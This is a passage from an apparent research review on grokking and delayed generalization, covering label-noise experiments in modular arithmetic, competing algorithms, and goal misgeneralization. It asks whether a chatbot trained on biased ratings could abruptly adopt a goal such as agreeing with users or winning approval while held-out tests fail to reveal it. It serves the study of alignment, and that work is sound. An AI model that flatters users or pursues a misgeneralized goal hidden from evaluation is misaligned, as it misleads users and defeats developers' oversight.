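Other explanations of the delay are still possible. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including slow learning of good internal representations, the scale of the starting weights, and instabilities in the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Another is a late change from "lazy" training, in which a network fits the data with the features it started with, to training that builds new ones. These explanations may all describe parts of the same process. No one has shown that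 any of them determines the timing of anything in a large language model, and Truong and colleagues call it an open question whether the kind of delay they study occurs in language tasks.

### A sudden rise with nothing to memorize

In the interview, Varma traced his best guess about slow learning to a blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. A network can memorize one answer without memorizing another, so each bit of progress helps immediately. A general circuit may need several parts that work only together, as in LawrenceC's explanation of fast switches. While some parts are weak, strengthening the others does little, so they all grow slowly. Once they all have some strength, each speeds up the others.

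Two numbers are enough to reproduce the effect. Let a and b be two adjustable weights whose product should equal 1, with loss

½(ab − 1)²

If the weights start equal and training follows the slope of the loss continuously, each weight changes at the rate

da/dt = (1 − ab) · b

Writing s for the product ab, and using a = b, this gives

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. When s is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the growth takes a long time to become visible. When s is near 1, growth slows because little error is left to correct. If s starts at 0.0001, it reaches 0.1 at about t = 3.5 and 0.9 at about t = 5.7. A starting value ten times smaller delays this rise by 1.15 units of time but doesn't change how long the rise takes.

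The number of parts makes a large difference. In each case in the table below, the factors start equal, with a product of 0.0001.

| Quantity that should equal 1 | Reaches 0.1 at | Reaches 0.9 at | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| ab | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| abc | 19.5 | 21.5 | 2.0 |

Progress is fastest at the start with one weight, but with three, almost nothing happens for nine-tenths of the time. The three-weight case resembles what Wang and colleagues derive for modular addition in a two-layer network with small starting weights. For each frequency, the network has three sets of weights, one for each of the two numbers being added and one for the answer, and each set grows in proportion to the product of the other two. The starting weights determine which frequency starts growing rapidly first, and weight decay eliminates the frequencies that grow too slowly.

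The example has no training set to memorize and no test set to fail on. It has a plateau followed by a fast rise, but no delay as defined here, because the model hasn't fitted anything during the plateau. Goals could form abruptly without grokking if they depend on several parts that are useless on their own.

But a large model learns many things, and its overall performance is an average of them. For example, a model might have 100 abilities that each follow the two-part curve and count for 1% of performance, with the midpoints of their rises one unit of time apart. Each ability goes from 10% to 90% in 2.2 units, so only two or three are partway at any moment. The average takes about 80 units to go from 10% to 90%, and its rate of increase varies by only about 0.2%. If the midpoints were at random times, the curve would be bumpier, but no single ability could move it by more than 1%.

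Differences in how often abilities matter and in their starting values can easily produce this scatter. An ability that matters in a tenth as many examples gets a tenth of the gradient, so its plateau and rise each last ten times as long. In the three-part case, starting each factor at 0.01 instead of 0.05 moves the midpoint of the rise from about t = 19 to about t = 99. Varma and colleagues compare their theory to a model by Michaud and colleagues in which networks learn many discrete algorithms and larger networks learn more of them.

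It is therefore arithmetically possible that smooth loss curves hide many small jumps, as Nanda and Lieberum speculate. But small jumps at scattered times are not a reason to expect a large one. A model's dispositions would consolidate suddenly only if many jumps happened together, perhaps because they all depended on one missing part, such as Orthonormal's shared optimizer. Without such a part, the flattering chatbot's praise, agreement and evasiveness could each appear abruptly, months of training apart, and its overall character would change gradually.

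### When the labels are wrong a fifth of the time

The next calculations are illustrations with invented numbers, not measurements of any model. Suppose a rater chooses between two replies and follows some rule 80% of the time, departing from it at random in the rest. A model that knows the rule can't tell which choices will break it. The lowest average loss it can reach is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50 nats

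and it gets there by giving the rule's answer a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a logit of ln 4, or about 1.39. Greater confidence now makes the loss worse. At a logit of 5 the average loss is 1.01 nats, more than the 0.69 that the model would get by tossing a coin.

With crisp labels, a larger logit always lowers the loss on the data, so only the weight penalty stops the logit from growing. Noisy labels change this because the loss on the data is then lowest at a logit of 1.39. Training still favors the more efficient of two circuits, but the benefit is smaller. If logits grow in proportion to the size of the weights, the reduction in the penalty from switching to the efficient circuit grows with the square of the logit, so it would be about 13 times smaller at a logit of 1.39 than at a logit of 5.

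Noise affects abruptness less. If the logit is the product of two weights and starts at 0.0001, noise lowers its early growth rate to 60% of the rate with crisp labels. The logit then takes about 12 units of time to reach a tenth of its ideal value and another 8 to reach nine-tenths. That is slower in absolute terms, but the rise takes up roughly the same share of the run as in the first two-weight example.

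If the model sees the same comparisons repeatedly, it can memorize the roughly 200 in every 1,000 that break the rule, so the floor of 0.50 nats no longer holds for the training set. If it learns only the rule, its training accuracy stays near 80% and there is no delay. If it memorizes everything first and finds the rule later, there can be a delay as in ordinary grokking. Experiments with corrupted labels can show which will happen, which the calculation can't determine.

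### Two rules that almost agree

Now suppose that two rules give the same answer on 99% of inputs, as "be encouraging about creative work" and "say whatever this rater would reward" might. With crisp labels and a logit of 5, a model that follows the wrong rule loses an extra 5 nats on each input where the rules differ. Averaged over all inputs, that is 0.05 nats per example. With the noisy labels and the ideal logit of ln 4, the extra loss on those inputs is only

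(0.8 − 0.2) · ln 4 ≈ 0.83 nats

which averages out to about 0.008 nats per example, a sixth as much. If the wrong rule saves more than that in the weight penalty, it has the lower total loss, and training that reaches the minimum will choose it.

A limited dataset makes the choice even less certain. The rules would disagree on about ten of 1,000 comparisons. With crisp labels, any one of those ten shows which rule is right. With the noisy labels, the wrong rule matches at least as many of the ten as the right rule about 3% of the time. With 300 comparisons, three of them informative, the wrong rule matches more of the three than the right rule about 10% of the time. A model that adopts the wrong rule in such a case has learned correctly from its data.

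A preference for efficiency can also leave a network with two competing dispositions, or select one of them because of a trivial difference in efficiency. In the model of competing circuits with κ = 1.2, suppose two rules produce the same logits on the training data, but one needs weights 10% larger. The more efficient rule gets 57% of the strength and the other gets 43%. On a new input where the rules conflict, the network's answer would depend on a narrow balance between them. If κ were 2 or more, the more efficient rule would get all the strength, however small its advantage.

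Near-equivalent rules also tend to add intermediate stages between memorizing and generalizing. A network could go from memorizing individual cases to "praise poems", then to "praise creative work", then to "be encouraging", with each rule a little more general and a little more efficient than the last. The network with 1,532 pairs, which stayed at 55% for 10 million epochs, shows that even modular addition can be learned in stages. More stages would mean smaller jumps, though each could still be abrupt.

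### Data that never repeat

The theory's account of memorization assumes that the network sees the same examples repeatedly. If every training example is new, storing the answer to one never lowers the loss later. Training loss and test loss then measure the same thing, because both are computed on examples the network hasn't seen. The network can't fit its training data while failing on new data, so there is no delay between fitting and generalizing. Learning can still be abrupt, because abruptness requires only parts that depend on each other, and new data don't remove that dependence. This fits the sudden drops in loss that Nanda and colleagues found in five-digit addition.

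Truong and colleagues also found no delay when they trained networks on abundant data to predict whether three hidden positions in a string contain an odd number of ones. In all 15 runs, held-out accuracy passed 95% at the same time as training accuracy or slightly before it. By the end of training, the squared size of the weights was 1.6 to 2 times what it had been when the networks first fitted their data, so there was no oversized memorized solution for weight decay to shrink.

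Stages of chatbot training differ in how much a model can memorize. A reward model trained several times on the same comparisons can memorize them, and weight decay could later favor a rule instead. A chatbot that writes new replies for the reward model to score has much less to memorize, although its prompts may repeat. If the chatbot acquired a goal at that stage, the change could still be abrupt, but developers would have no reason to expect a long period first of doing well on the training data and badly on everything else.

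## Experiments that make algorithmic tasks noisy

Noisy labels may or may not remove the delay in grokking, depending on whether a network memorizes the errors before it finds the rule. Researchers have tested this by corrupting labels in modular arithmetic. Their networks often memorized the errors first, and some still learned the rule when a third of their training labels were wrong.

### A third of the answers wrong

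Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, took half of the table for addition modulo 97, roughly 4,700 pairs, and replaced 35% of the answers (about 1,650) with random numbers. They trained a small network on this half and tested it on the other half, which kept its correct answers. The outcome depended on the strength of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Effect on the wrong labels |
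|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 100% | close to 100% | network memorizes them |
| 5 | between 65% and 100% | close to 100% | network memorizes some |
| 15 | close to 65% | close to 100% | network ignores them |
| 20 | falls to guessing | reaches 100%, then falls to guessing | network ignores them, then loses the rule too |

At a weight decay of 15, the network gave the true sum even for pairs that were mislabeled in training, so it scored higher on unseen pairs than on its training set. At 20, the penalty eventually shrank the weights so much that they no longer encoded the rule.

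With weight decay, the network first memorized its examples and grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training labels and the unseen pairs. Later it forgot the incorrect labels it had memorized, and training accuracy fell suddenly from 100% to about 65%. Someone watching only training accuracy would have missed the grokking and probably mistaken the later drop for a fault.

The rule and the wrong labels were stored in largely separate parts of the network. The researchers scored each neuron (one of the intermediate values the network computes) by how closely its weights followed a single wave, as the rotation method requires. In the network trained without weight decay, removing the least wavelike neurons destroyed its memory of the wrong labels but left its accuracy on unseen pairs high. Removing the most wavelike neurons did the reverse. Weight decay turned memorizing neurons into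 generalizing ones.

Most of these networks trained on squared error, which made their task easier than a language model's would be. When Doshi and colleagues switched to the logarithmic loss that language models use, the networks needed much more regularization and ignored the errors only within a narrow range of weight decay. Wang and colleagues found a similar range with that loss when they trained on 80% of the table with only 10% of the labels wrong. Without weight decay, their network fitted every training label and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001 it learned both the rule and the errors, at 0.0005 it ignored the errors, and at 0.001 it failed to converge.

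### Where generalization fails

Networks don't stop generalizing at any single noise level. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) measured the decline in generalization in networks trained on 30% of the same table, with 15 random starts at each noise level. The last column below shows how the networks performed after Swaroop replaced their weights with idealized waves.

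| Wrong labels | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Accuracy with idealized weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

Doshi and colleagues count a network as generalizing if it gets at least 90% of unseen pairs right. By that standard, Swaroop's networks stopped generalizing somewhere between 5% and 10% noise, while Doshi and colleagues' networks still generalized at 35%. The amount of correct data probably explains part of the difference. Swaroop's networks were trained on about 2,540 correct sums at 10% noise, and Doshi and colleagues' on about 3,060 at 35%. Swaroop also used the logarithmic loss.

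The last column shows that the networks had learned much more than their accuracy indicated. For each neuron, Swaroop found the strongest frequency in its weights and the position of that wave, then substituted a clean wave with the same frequency and position, discarding everything else the neuron had stored. At 30% noise, the original networks did worse than guessing, but the cleaned-up versions were almost always right. As a control, Swaroop ran the procedure on random weights and concluded that it does not create the algorithm by itself. The procedure also recovered substantial accuracy from copies saved when the networks had just finished memorizing, before any of them generalized.

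*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) raised the label noise to 80%. The networks' unfiltered output followed the wrong labels, but keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron restored near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. In a transformer, a similar filter raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

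Both rescues depend on knowing that addition uses waves. Liu and Lu also tried a method that assumes nothing about the task and keeps only the neurons that could influence the output most. It helped much less, because the rule and the errors were mixed in the same neurons. Doshi and colleagues found a cleaner separation, perhaps because the neurons in the two studies respond differently to their input. If noise hid a disposition in a chatbot in the same way, researchers would have no equivalent of the waves to look for.

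### Noise and the length of the wait

In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, but learned to handle unseen pairs much later. This delay was longer when more labels were wrong. The networks were large enough to memorize every error, so the noise did not remove the delay.

The jump in accuracy on unseen pairs was more fragile. Under weak weight decay, accuracy rose late and slowly. When Liu and Lu used plain gradient descent with 30% wrong labels, only one of the settings they tried produced noticeable generalization. After 200,000 epochs, accuracy on unseen pairs in that setting was fairly low but still rising.

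Noise can also cause a late improvement in test accuracy. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), test accuracy dipped partway through training and then recovered when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The dip was deeper at 20% and absent with clean labels. This pattern is called double descent, and someone who began measuring at the bottom of the dip could easily mistake the recovery for grokking.

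Networks can also learn wrong labels before right ones. Liu and Lu trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, it matched 10.75% of the wrong labels and only 2.89% of the right ones, but after the second pass the figures were 5.71% and 48.09%. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the same effect in modular addition. Two correct sums that share their first number always have different answers, but random labels are sometimes the same, and early in training each such match lets one example help with another. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear when each update uses a small part of the data. Language models are trained that way, so the effect is not a reason to expect a chatbot to learn its raters' mistakes first.

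### Operations that don't fit together

Arithmetic can also be made less tidy by using an irregular rule instead of adding noise. Power and colleagues trained a network on a table whose rule was to divide if the second number is odd and subtract if it is even. The network still learned to fill in the missing cells. So a network can learn a somewhat awkward rule, although theirs never learned x³ + xy² + y.

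Some operations fall between these cases, and a network can learn them only with a lot of data or by training on other operations too. Furuta and colleagues found that a network needed at most 30% of the table to learn (a + b)², but 80% to learn a² + ab + b², which differs by a single ab. But a network that trained on 30% of the tables for a² + b², a² + ab + b² and (a + b)² together learned a² + ab + b² too. Other mixtures were less successful. Combining (a + b)³ with a harder cubic improved accuracy on unseen pairs, but it leveled off below 100%. A network needed more than 30% of each table to learn addition, subtraction and multiplication together, though it needed at most 30% to learn each one alone.

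What a network has already learned can also make a new task harder to learn. Furuta and colleagues took parts of networks that had learned one operation, froze them, and trained the rest on another. Parts from addition helped the network learn 2a + b. But with every frozen part they tried, the network failed to learn a³ + ab, which a fresh network could learn from 90% of its table.

These mixtures resemble chatbot training more closely than a single table does, because a chatbot learns many things at once from overlapping examples. The difficult polynomial became learnable only alongside related ones, which gives some support to the idea that dispositions could form together if they depend on a shared part. The results are not evidence that a mixture generally produces a single solution. Furuta and colleagues also warn that grokking may not always share its underlying dynamics with ordinary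 machine learning.

### The same sums with a shorter wait

The length of the delay depends heavily on choices unrelated to how clean the task is. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, carried out 960 training runs on clean modular arithmetic to find out which choices matter. Their main experiment tested 16 combinations of four settings on addition modulo 113, each from ten random starts. The first two settings were weight decay and projection, which rescales the vector carrying information through the network to length 1 after every step. The other two were a normalized readout, which gives the weights behind each answer's score the same length, and multiplying all the scores by 10.

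The table shows how many runs passed 95% accuracy on unseen pairs within 50,000 epochs, and the average epoch at which they did. All of these runs used weight decay.

| Normalized readout | Score multiplier | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 2 of 10, epoch 44,100 | 10 of 10, epoch 4,500 |
| No | 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 21,900 | 10 of 10, epoch 2,760 |
| Yes | 1 | 10 of 10, epoch 24,680 | 10 of 10, epoch 660 |
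| Yes | 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 9,420 | 10 of 10, epoch 820 |

Projection shortened the wait before generalization by a factor of 8 to 37. But no network with projection generalized without both weight decay and a normalized readout. Hampton and colleagues could not tell whether projection helps because of the shape it imposes or because it changes the size of the scores.

They also tried starting the network with its numbers already represented as sine and cosine waves, which is part of the solution. With weight decay but no projection, eight of ten such runs generalized, but they still took 28,550 epochs on average. With projection, a normalized readout and larger scores, the same starting point shortened the delay only from 1,240 epochs to 720.

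The fast recipe succeeded in all ten runs on multiplication modulo 113, but in only one of ten on subtraction and in none on addition modulo 59. The learned rule also did not always last. When Hampton and colleagues trained two-layer networks for the full 50,000 epochs, all 25 runs with the fast recipe passed 95%, but seven later fell to 95% or lower at least once, and only 20 finished above it. In the slower baseline, 22 of 25 runs fell back at some point, and 23 finished above 95%.

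Language models usually normalize their internal vectors too, but with methods that constrain the vectors less than projection does. Hampton and colleagues tested the two common methods without weight decay, and no run generalized. We therefore can't conclude that normalization has already removed the delay from large models.

Changing the size of the starting weights can be enough to create or remove the delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) varied only that size, keeping the data, architecture and regularization the same. In modular addition, the delay began to appear when the starting weights were about 0.4 times their usual size. In a task based on the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, it began to appear at about three times the usual size. *Omnigrok* had already used the same method to induce grokking outside arithmetic. But a delay that appears when researchers enlarge the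 starting weights is poor evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

Less evidence exists about noise outside arithmetic. Doshi and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with corrupted labels, and moderate weight decay again kept it from fitting the wrong labels and let it do well on clean test images. They did not determine which parts of the network were responsible for generalization. The experiment shows that a network can learn to classify images despite random label errors, but it doesn't show that this learning has to be late or sudden.

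### Random errors and shared biases

Random errors are easier to overcome than you would expect from their frequency. When Liu and Lu corrupted 80% of the labels, they spread the errors evenly over 112 wrong answers. Each wrong answer therefore appeared for about 0.7% of the pairs with a given sum, while the right one appeared for 20%, or 28 times as often. According to a theorem by Wang and colleagues about early training with small weights, random labels reduce the push towards the rule by the share of noise, so 10% noise leaves 90% of the push. They also add an error that averages to zero.

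The most impressive result in arithmetic can't carry over to preference data, because a rater who compares two replies has only one wrong answer to choose. If 35% of the choices are wrong, the right answer leads by 65% to 35%. In the arithmetic task, the right answer also had 65%, but each wrong answer had less than half a percent. When 50% of the choices are wrong, the comparisons contain no information about the rule, and at 80% a model trained on them would learn the opposite rule.

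Learning from comparisons is still possible when errors are random and less common. Noise also does less damage if it changes during training. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyzes a method that adds random noise to the labels during training. In that analysis, the noise stops memorization from growing while the network keeps learning the real signal. In a stored comparison, however, the rater's mistake stays the same every time the model trains on it. Developers could instead record what share of raters preferred each reply. A model could then match that share without having to memorize dissenting ratings as exceptions.

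A bias that raters share is harder to deal with than random error. Suppose raters choose the more accurate reply 80% of the time, and all their errors occur when the user has stated an opinion, because they then prefer the reply that agrees. The rule "be accurate" fits 80% of the comparisons, while "be accurate, but agree with users who have stated an opinion" fits all of them. Weight decay can remove 1,650 random errors because the network has to store each one separately. The network can store this bias as a single exception, so training that favors simple solutions would probably keep it, and more data would only reinforce it.

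Using more raters doesn't solve the problem either. If five raters each make independent errors 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five wrongly prefer flattery, voting doesn't remove the error. For the same reason, you can't learn much about shared errors from how often raters disagree. An AI system that grades every reply may be more consistent than a group of people, but any bias it has will affect the whole dataset.

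Doshi and colleagues mention biased annotation as one source of wrong labels in real datasets, but tested only random errors. Liu and Lu came closest to testing structured errors, using a network that had to give 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 the same answer. It could not memorize all the random errors, because these usually gave the two sums different labels. When Liu and Lu made the errors symmetrical, a wide enough network memorized every one. Errors that match a network's structure are evidently easier for it to memorize, but the symmetrical errors were still random in every other respect.

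*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) includes an AI-generated proposal for a simple, direct test, which would compare random errors in modular arithmetic with consistent ones, in which specific labels are always swapped. If every 26 in the table became 27, for example, a network could learn to add and then make the same substitution.

Random noise alone does not invalidate the comparison with grokking, because networks can memorize the errors and still find the rule later. A bias shared by the raters would not necessarily invalidate it either. Consistent errors are predictable, so a model could grok a clean rule from them, though not the rule its developers wanted. The arithmetic experiments would reveal such a rule because they test networks against the correct table. Developers who test a chatbot on held-back comparisons from the same raters have no such table, and those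 comparisons contain the same bias. If the raters favored agreement and the chatbot abruptly began to agree with every user who stated an opinion, its score on the held-back comparisons would improve.

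## Experiments in which the data fit more than one rule

Each cell of an addition table has one right answer, but networks trained on the same table can compute it by different internal methods, sometimes because of their design and sometimes only because of their random starting weights. This qualifies the contrast between arithmetic, which has a single rule, and chatbot training, which has many near-equivalent ones. Near-equivalent rules for behavior lead to different responses to new requests, and researchers have studied this more worrying case using grammar, pairs of sentences and simple video games.

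### Adding with a clock or a pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that place the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm, its name for the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found, adds the two numbers' angles. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle.

In the earlier example, 3 + 4 modulo 5, the number 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288 degrees, so the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 252 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is where the answer 2 sits. The sums 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 also give 2, and their halfway points lie at 72 degrees, on the same line through the center. Each answer has its own line, and the network has to find which line the halfway point is closest to.

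The pizza is easier for some networks because it needs averages and absolute values, while the clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers. But it has a weakness, which shows in the score it gives to a candidate answer c:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point then falls near the center, where all the lines meet. In the example, 1 + 1 keeps its full score, but 0 + 2 keeps only 31%. Zhong and colleagues worked modulo 59, where the worst pairs keep less than 3%. Their pizza network made up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. With only one circle left, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network got them all right.

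A network's design influenced which method it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between symbols. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza method, while those with strong attention mostly learned the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock. Many networks learned neither method. Among those that got every unseen sum right, only 34% of one-layer networks had placed their numbers on circles, as had between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others had arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work to analyze.

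Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded one of the original clock networks and examined all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, rather than one at a time. The neurons' inputs formed the same filled disc as in a pizza network. They also compared 703 trained networks (the paper's appendix says 703 of each design) and found almost the same pattern with fixed and with adjustable attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A design that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, produced a doughnut shape, of which the disc is a flattened version.

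*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) fits the known methods into one scheme. The scheme resembles a classical trick for finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors as 91 can, but a network can do something similar. Each neuron responds to a group of candidate answers, neurons with different frequencies respond to different groups, and only the right answer belongs to all of them.

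This scheme also explains why networks need so few frequencies. A theorem by McCracken and colleagues shows that, modulo 113, six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of keeping every wrong answer's score at least 10% below the right one's. For a table with ten times as many numbers, eight are enough. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 frequencies available modulo 113, and a great many of those sets would work. Whether networks that use different sets have learned the same algorithm depends on how much detail matters.

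### Learning to combine rearrangements

A similar dispute concerns a harder table. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Power and colleagues trained a network that learned to fill in this group's 120 × 120 table.

*A Toy Model of Universality* uses irreducible representations to explain what such networks learn. A representation assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to every rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one rearrangement after the other. It is irreducible if it can't be broken into smaller representations. The simplest useful one assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. On this account, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product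 with the matrix for each candidate answer. The frequencies in modular addition are a special case of irreducible representations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that their networks multiplied matrices, except in the simple case of 1 and −1. The neurons instead responded to cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that send object 1 to position 5. Twenty-five yes-or-no facts, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects. They trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six, and more than 99% of the neurons responded to cosets at least to some degree.

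Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both accounts describe real properties of single neurons but don't explain how the neurons work together. They reason that if you understand a network, you should be able to prove that it is accurate faster than by trying every input, and they applied this test to 100 networks trained on the five-object table. Their attempt to turn the coset account into a proof guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. Their own combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but nothing for about half, even though those networks were also accurate.

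Some of the unexplained networks had larger weights and a higher loss than the others. They had learned the table by a less efficient method and stayed with it. This matters for the argument from grokking because it means pressure towards efficiency doesn't guarantee the most efficient solution, even when the data are clean and complete answers exist.

Efficiency still affects which representation a network is likely to learn. Two of the representations for five objects use matrices of the same size, but Wu and colleagues calculate that a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for one and 100 for the other. Networks learn the one that needs fewer neurons much more often. Across all the representations, the fewer neurons a representation needs, the more often networks learn it.

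The starting weights largely decide the rest. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified two-layer network, each neuron almost always ends up with a single irreducible representation. If the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, as in addition, every representation is equally likely, except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. The representation that is strongest in a neuron at the start remains, and the others shrink exponentially fast. In this simplified case, the outcome is therefore settled before training begins but can't be predicted from the data. He and colleagues trained on the complete table, so their result does not apply to the delay.

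The order in which representations appear can depend on the task as well. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) trained networks to combine sequences of two to five symmetries of a triangle, which has six. The networks learned the one-dimensional representation before the two-dimensional one, and the gap between them grew with the length of the sequence. The experimenters also changed the size of the starting weights from one length to the next, which may account for some of that growth.

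### Rules that agree only in training

All the solutions described so far produce the same table. Machine learning researchers call it underspecification when the training data fit rules that disagree on other inputs.

Some English questions fit more than one rule. To turn "the dog will chase the cat that can climb" into a question, you move "will" to the front. From this, a learner could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "the dog that can bark will sleep". The first gives "can the dog that bark will sleep?", and the second, which depends on the sentence's hierarchical structure, gives "will the dog that can bark sleep?"

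In 2023, Murty and colleagues trained transformers on sentences that fit both rules. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* reports that the networks soon handled new sentences like those in training, but many began to apply the hierarchical rule only after much longer training. Networks of intermediate depth did this better than very shallow or very deep ones.

This is probably the closest experimental match to the story about goals, because the data fit two rules and the change still came late. The delay differs somewhat from the one in modular addition, where the network at first fails on every kind of unseen example. Murty and colleagues' networks already generalized, but later changed the rule they generalized by. Ordinary held-out sentences could not have revealed the change, because both rules give the right answers on them. A chatbot's goal might similarly change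 from "be encouraging" to "win approval" without changing its test score.

Training doesn't always settle on either rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis varied the mixture of training sentences. Some mixtures reliably led to the hierarchical rule and others to the word-order rule. With intermediate mixtures, networks that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples) ended up with different rules. Some of these runs never stopped changing how they treated the unfamiliar sentences, and the runs that became stable were those that had settled on one rule.

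In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen published *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, an experiment of the kind that Hubinger cites as evidence of path dependence. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT further on the same data, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the examples. For most such data, a model can use the shortcut of answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. On ordinary held-out pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

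A developer who had trained only one of those copies could not have used its ordinary score to guess where it fell in that range. Because the scores come from finished models, they can't show whether any copy suddenly started or stopped using the shortcut.

Grammar and sentence pairs involve rules for giving answers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues studied something closer to goals. They trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner during training, the agent tended to go to that corner wherever the cheese was.

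The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies in levels it had never seen. By the definition used here, that is at least close to having a goal, since it reached the same place by different means. But it isn't clear which goal, because "get to the end of the level" and "keep moving right" fit this behavior equally well. A test that separates two candidate goals may therefore leave others possible. Putting the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. The wrong rule loses very little reward when the two rules almost never disagree, but these levels made the loss large enough to matter.

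These four studies date from 2020 to 2024 and used networks far smaller than a current chatbot. The work from 2025 and 2026 described above doesn't update their findings, because it deals with arithmetic and groups, where the competing solutions give the same answers. The older studies show that a network can score well on familiar data by following any of several rules, and that chance can decide which one it learns. They don't show how often this happens in models trained on far more varied data, where the rules give different answers in more situations.

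### Single runs and averages

The group experiments are more informative about the timing of a change than about its direction. *A Toy Model of Universality* reports 50 networks that learned the five-object table from different random seeds. All of them grokked suddenly, but they varied in which representations they used and the order in which they learned them. In the most closely studied network, the representation made of 1 and −1 appeared at around epoch 250 and a four-dimensional one at around epoch 50,000. Having several possible solutions evidently didn't make learning gradual.

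Stander and colleagues saw something similar inside their networks. In a typical run, the neurons' responses went rapidly from having no relation to cosets to matching them almost exactly, at about the time the loss on unseen examples became small. The timing varied between runs. Individual neurons took longer. One already responded strongly to a single coset at step 100,000, but its responses to the other cosets were still spread out, and narrowed only by step 130,000.

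Averaging over many runs can hide both sudden jumps and differences in the rules networks learn. Suppose that 50 networks each go from 0% to 100% accuracy within 500 steps, and that their jumps are spread evenly between steps 10,000 and 50,000. The average accuracy then climbs steadily for about 40,000 steps, although no network took more than 500 steps to rise. If the runs end with different rules, the final average can also mislead. When 60 networks out of 100 adopt the hierarchical rule and 40 the other, the average on separating sentences is 60%, which looks like a half-learned rule that no network actually has. Developers of a large chatbot train one main model at a time, so a smooth average would give them little assurance that their own model will change gradually.

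A run that seems to have failed to settle may also just be slow. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained small transformers on multiplication and on six groups, with 20 random seeds for each task. For the symmetries of a 16-sided polygon, 14 of the 20 runs had grokked by step 12,000. With a limit of 20,000 steps, 19 grokked, so five of the six apparent failures were only slow. Across all tasks, 179 of 180 runs eventually grokked. Every run on a given task finished memorizing at the same saved checkpoint, so the time at which a network fitted its training data could not be used to predict when it would generalize.

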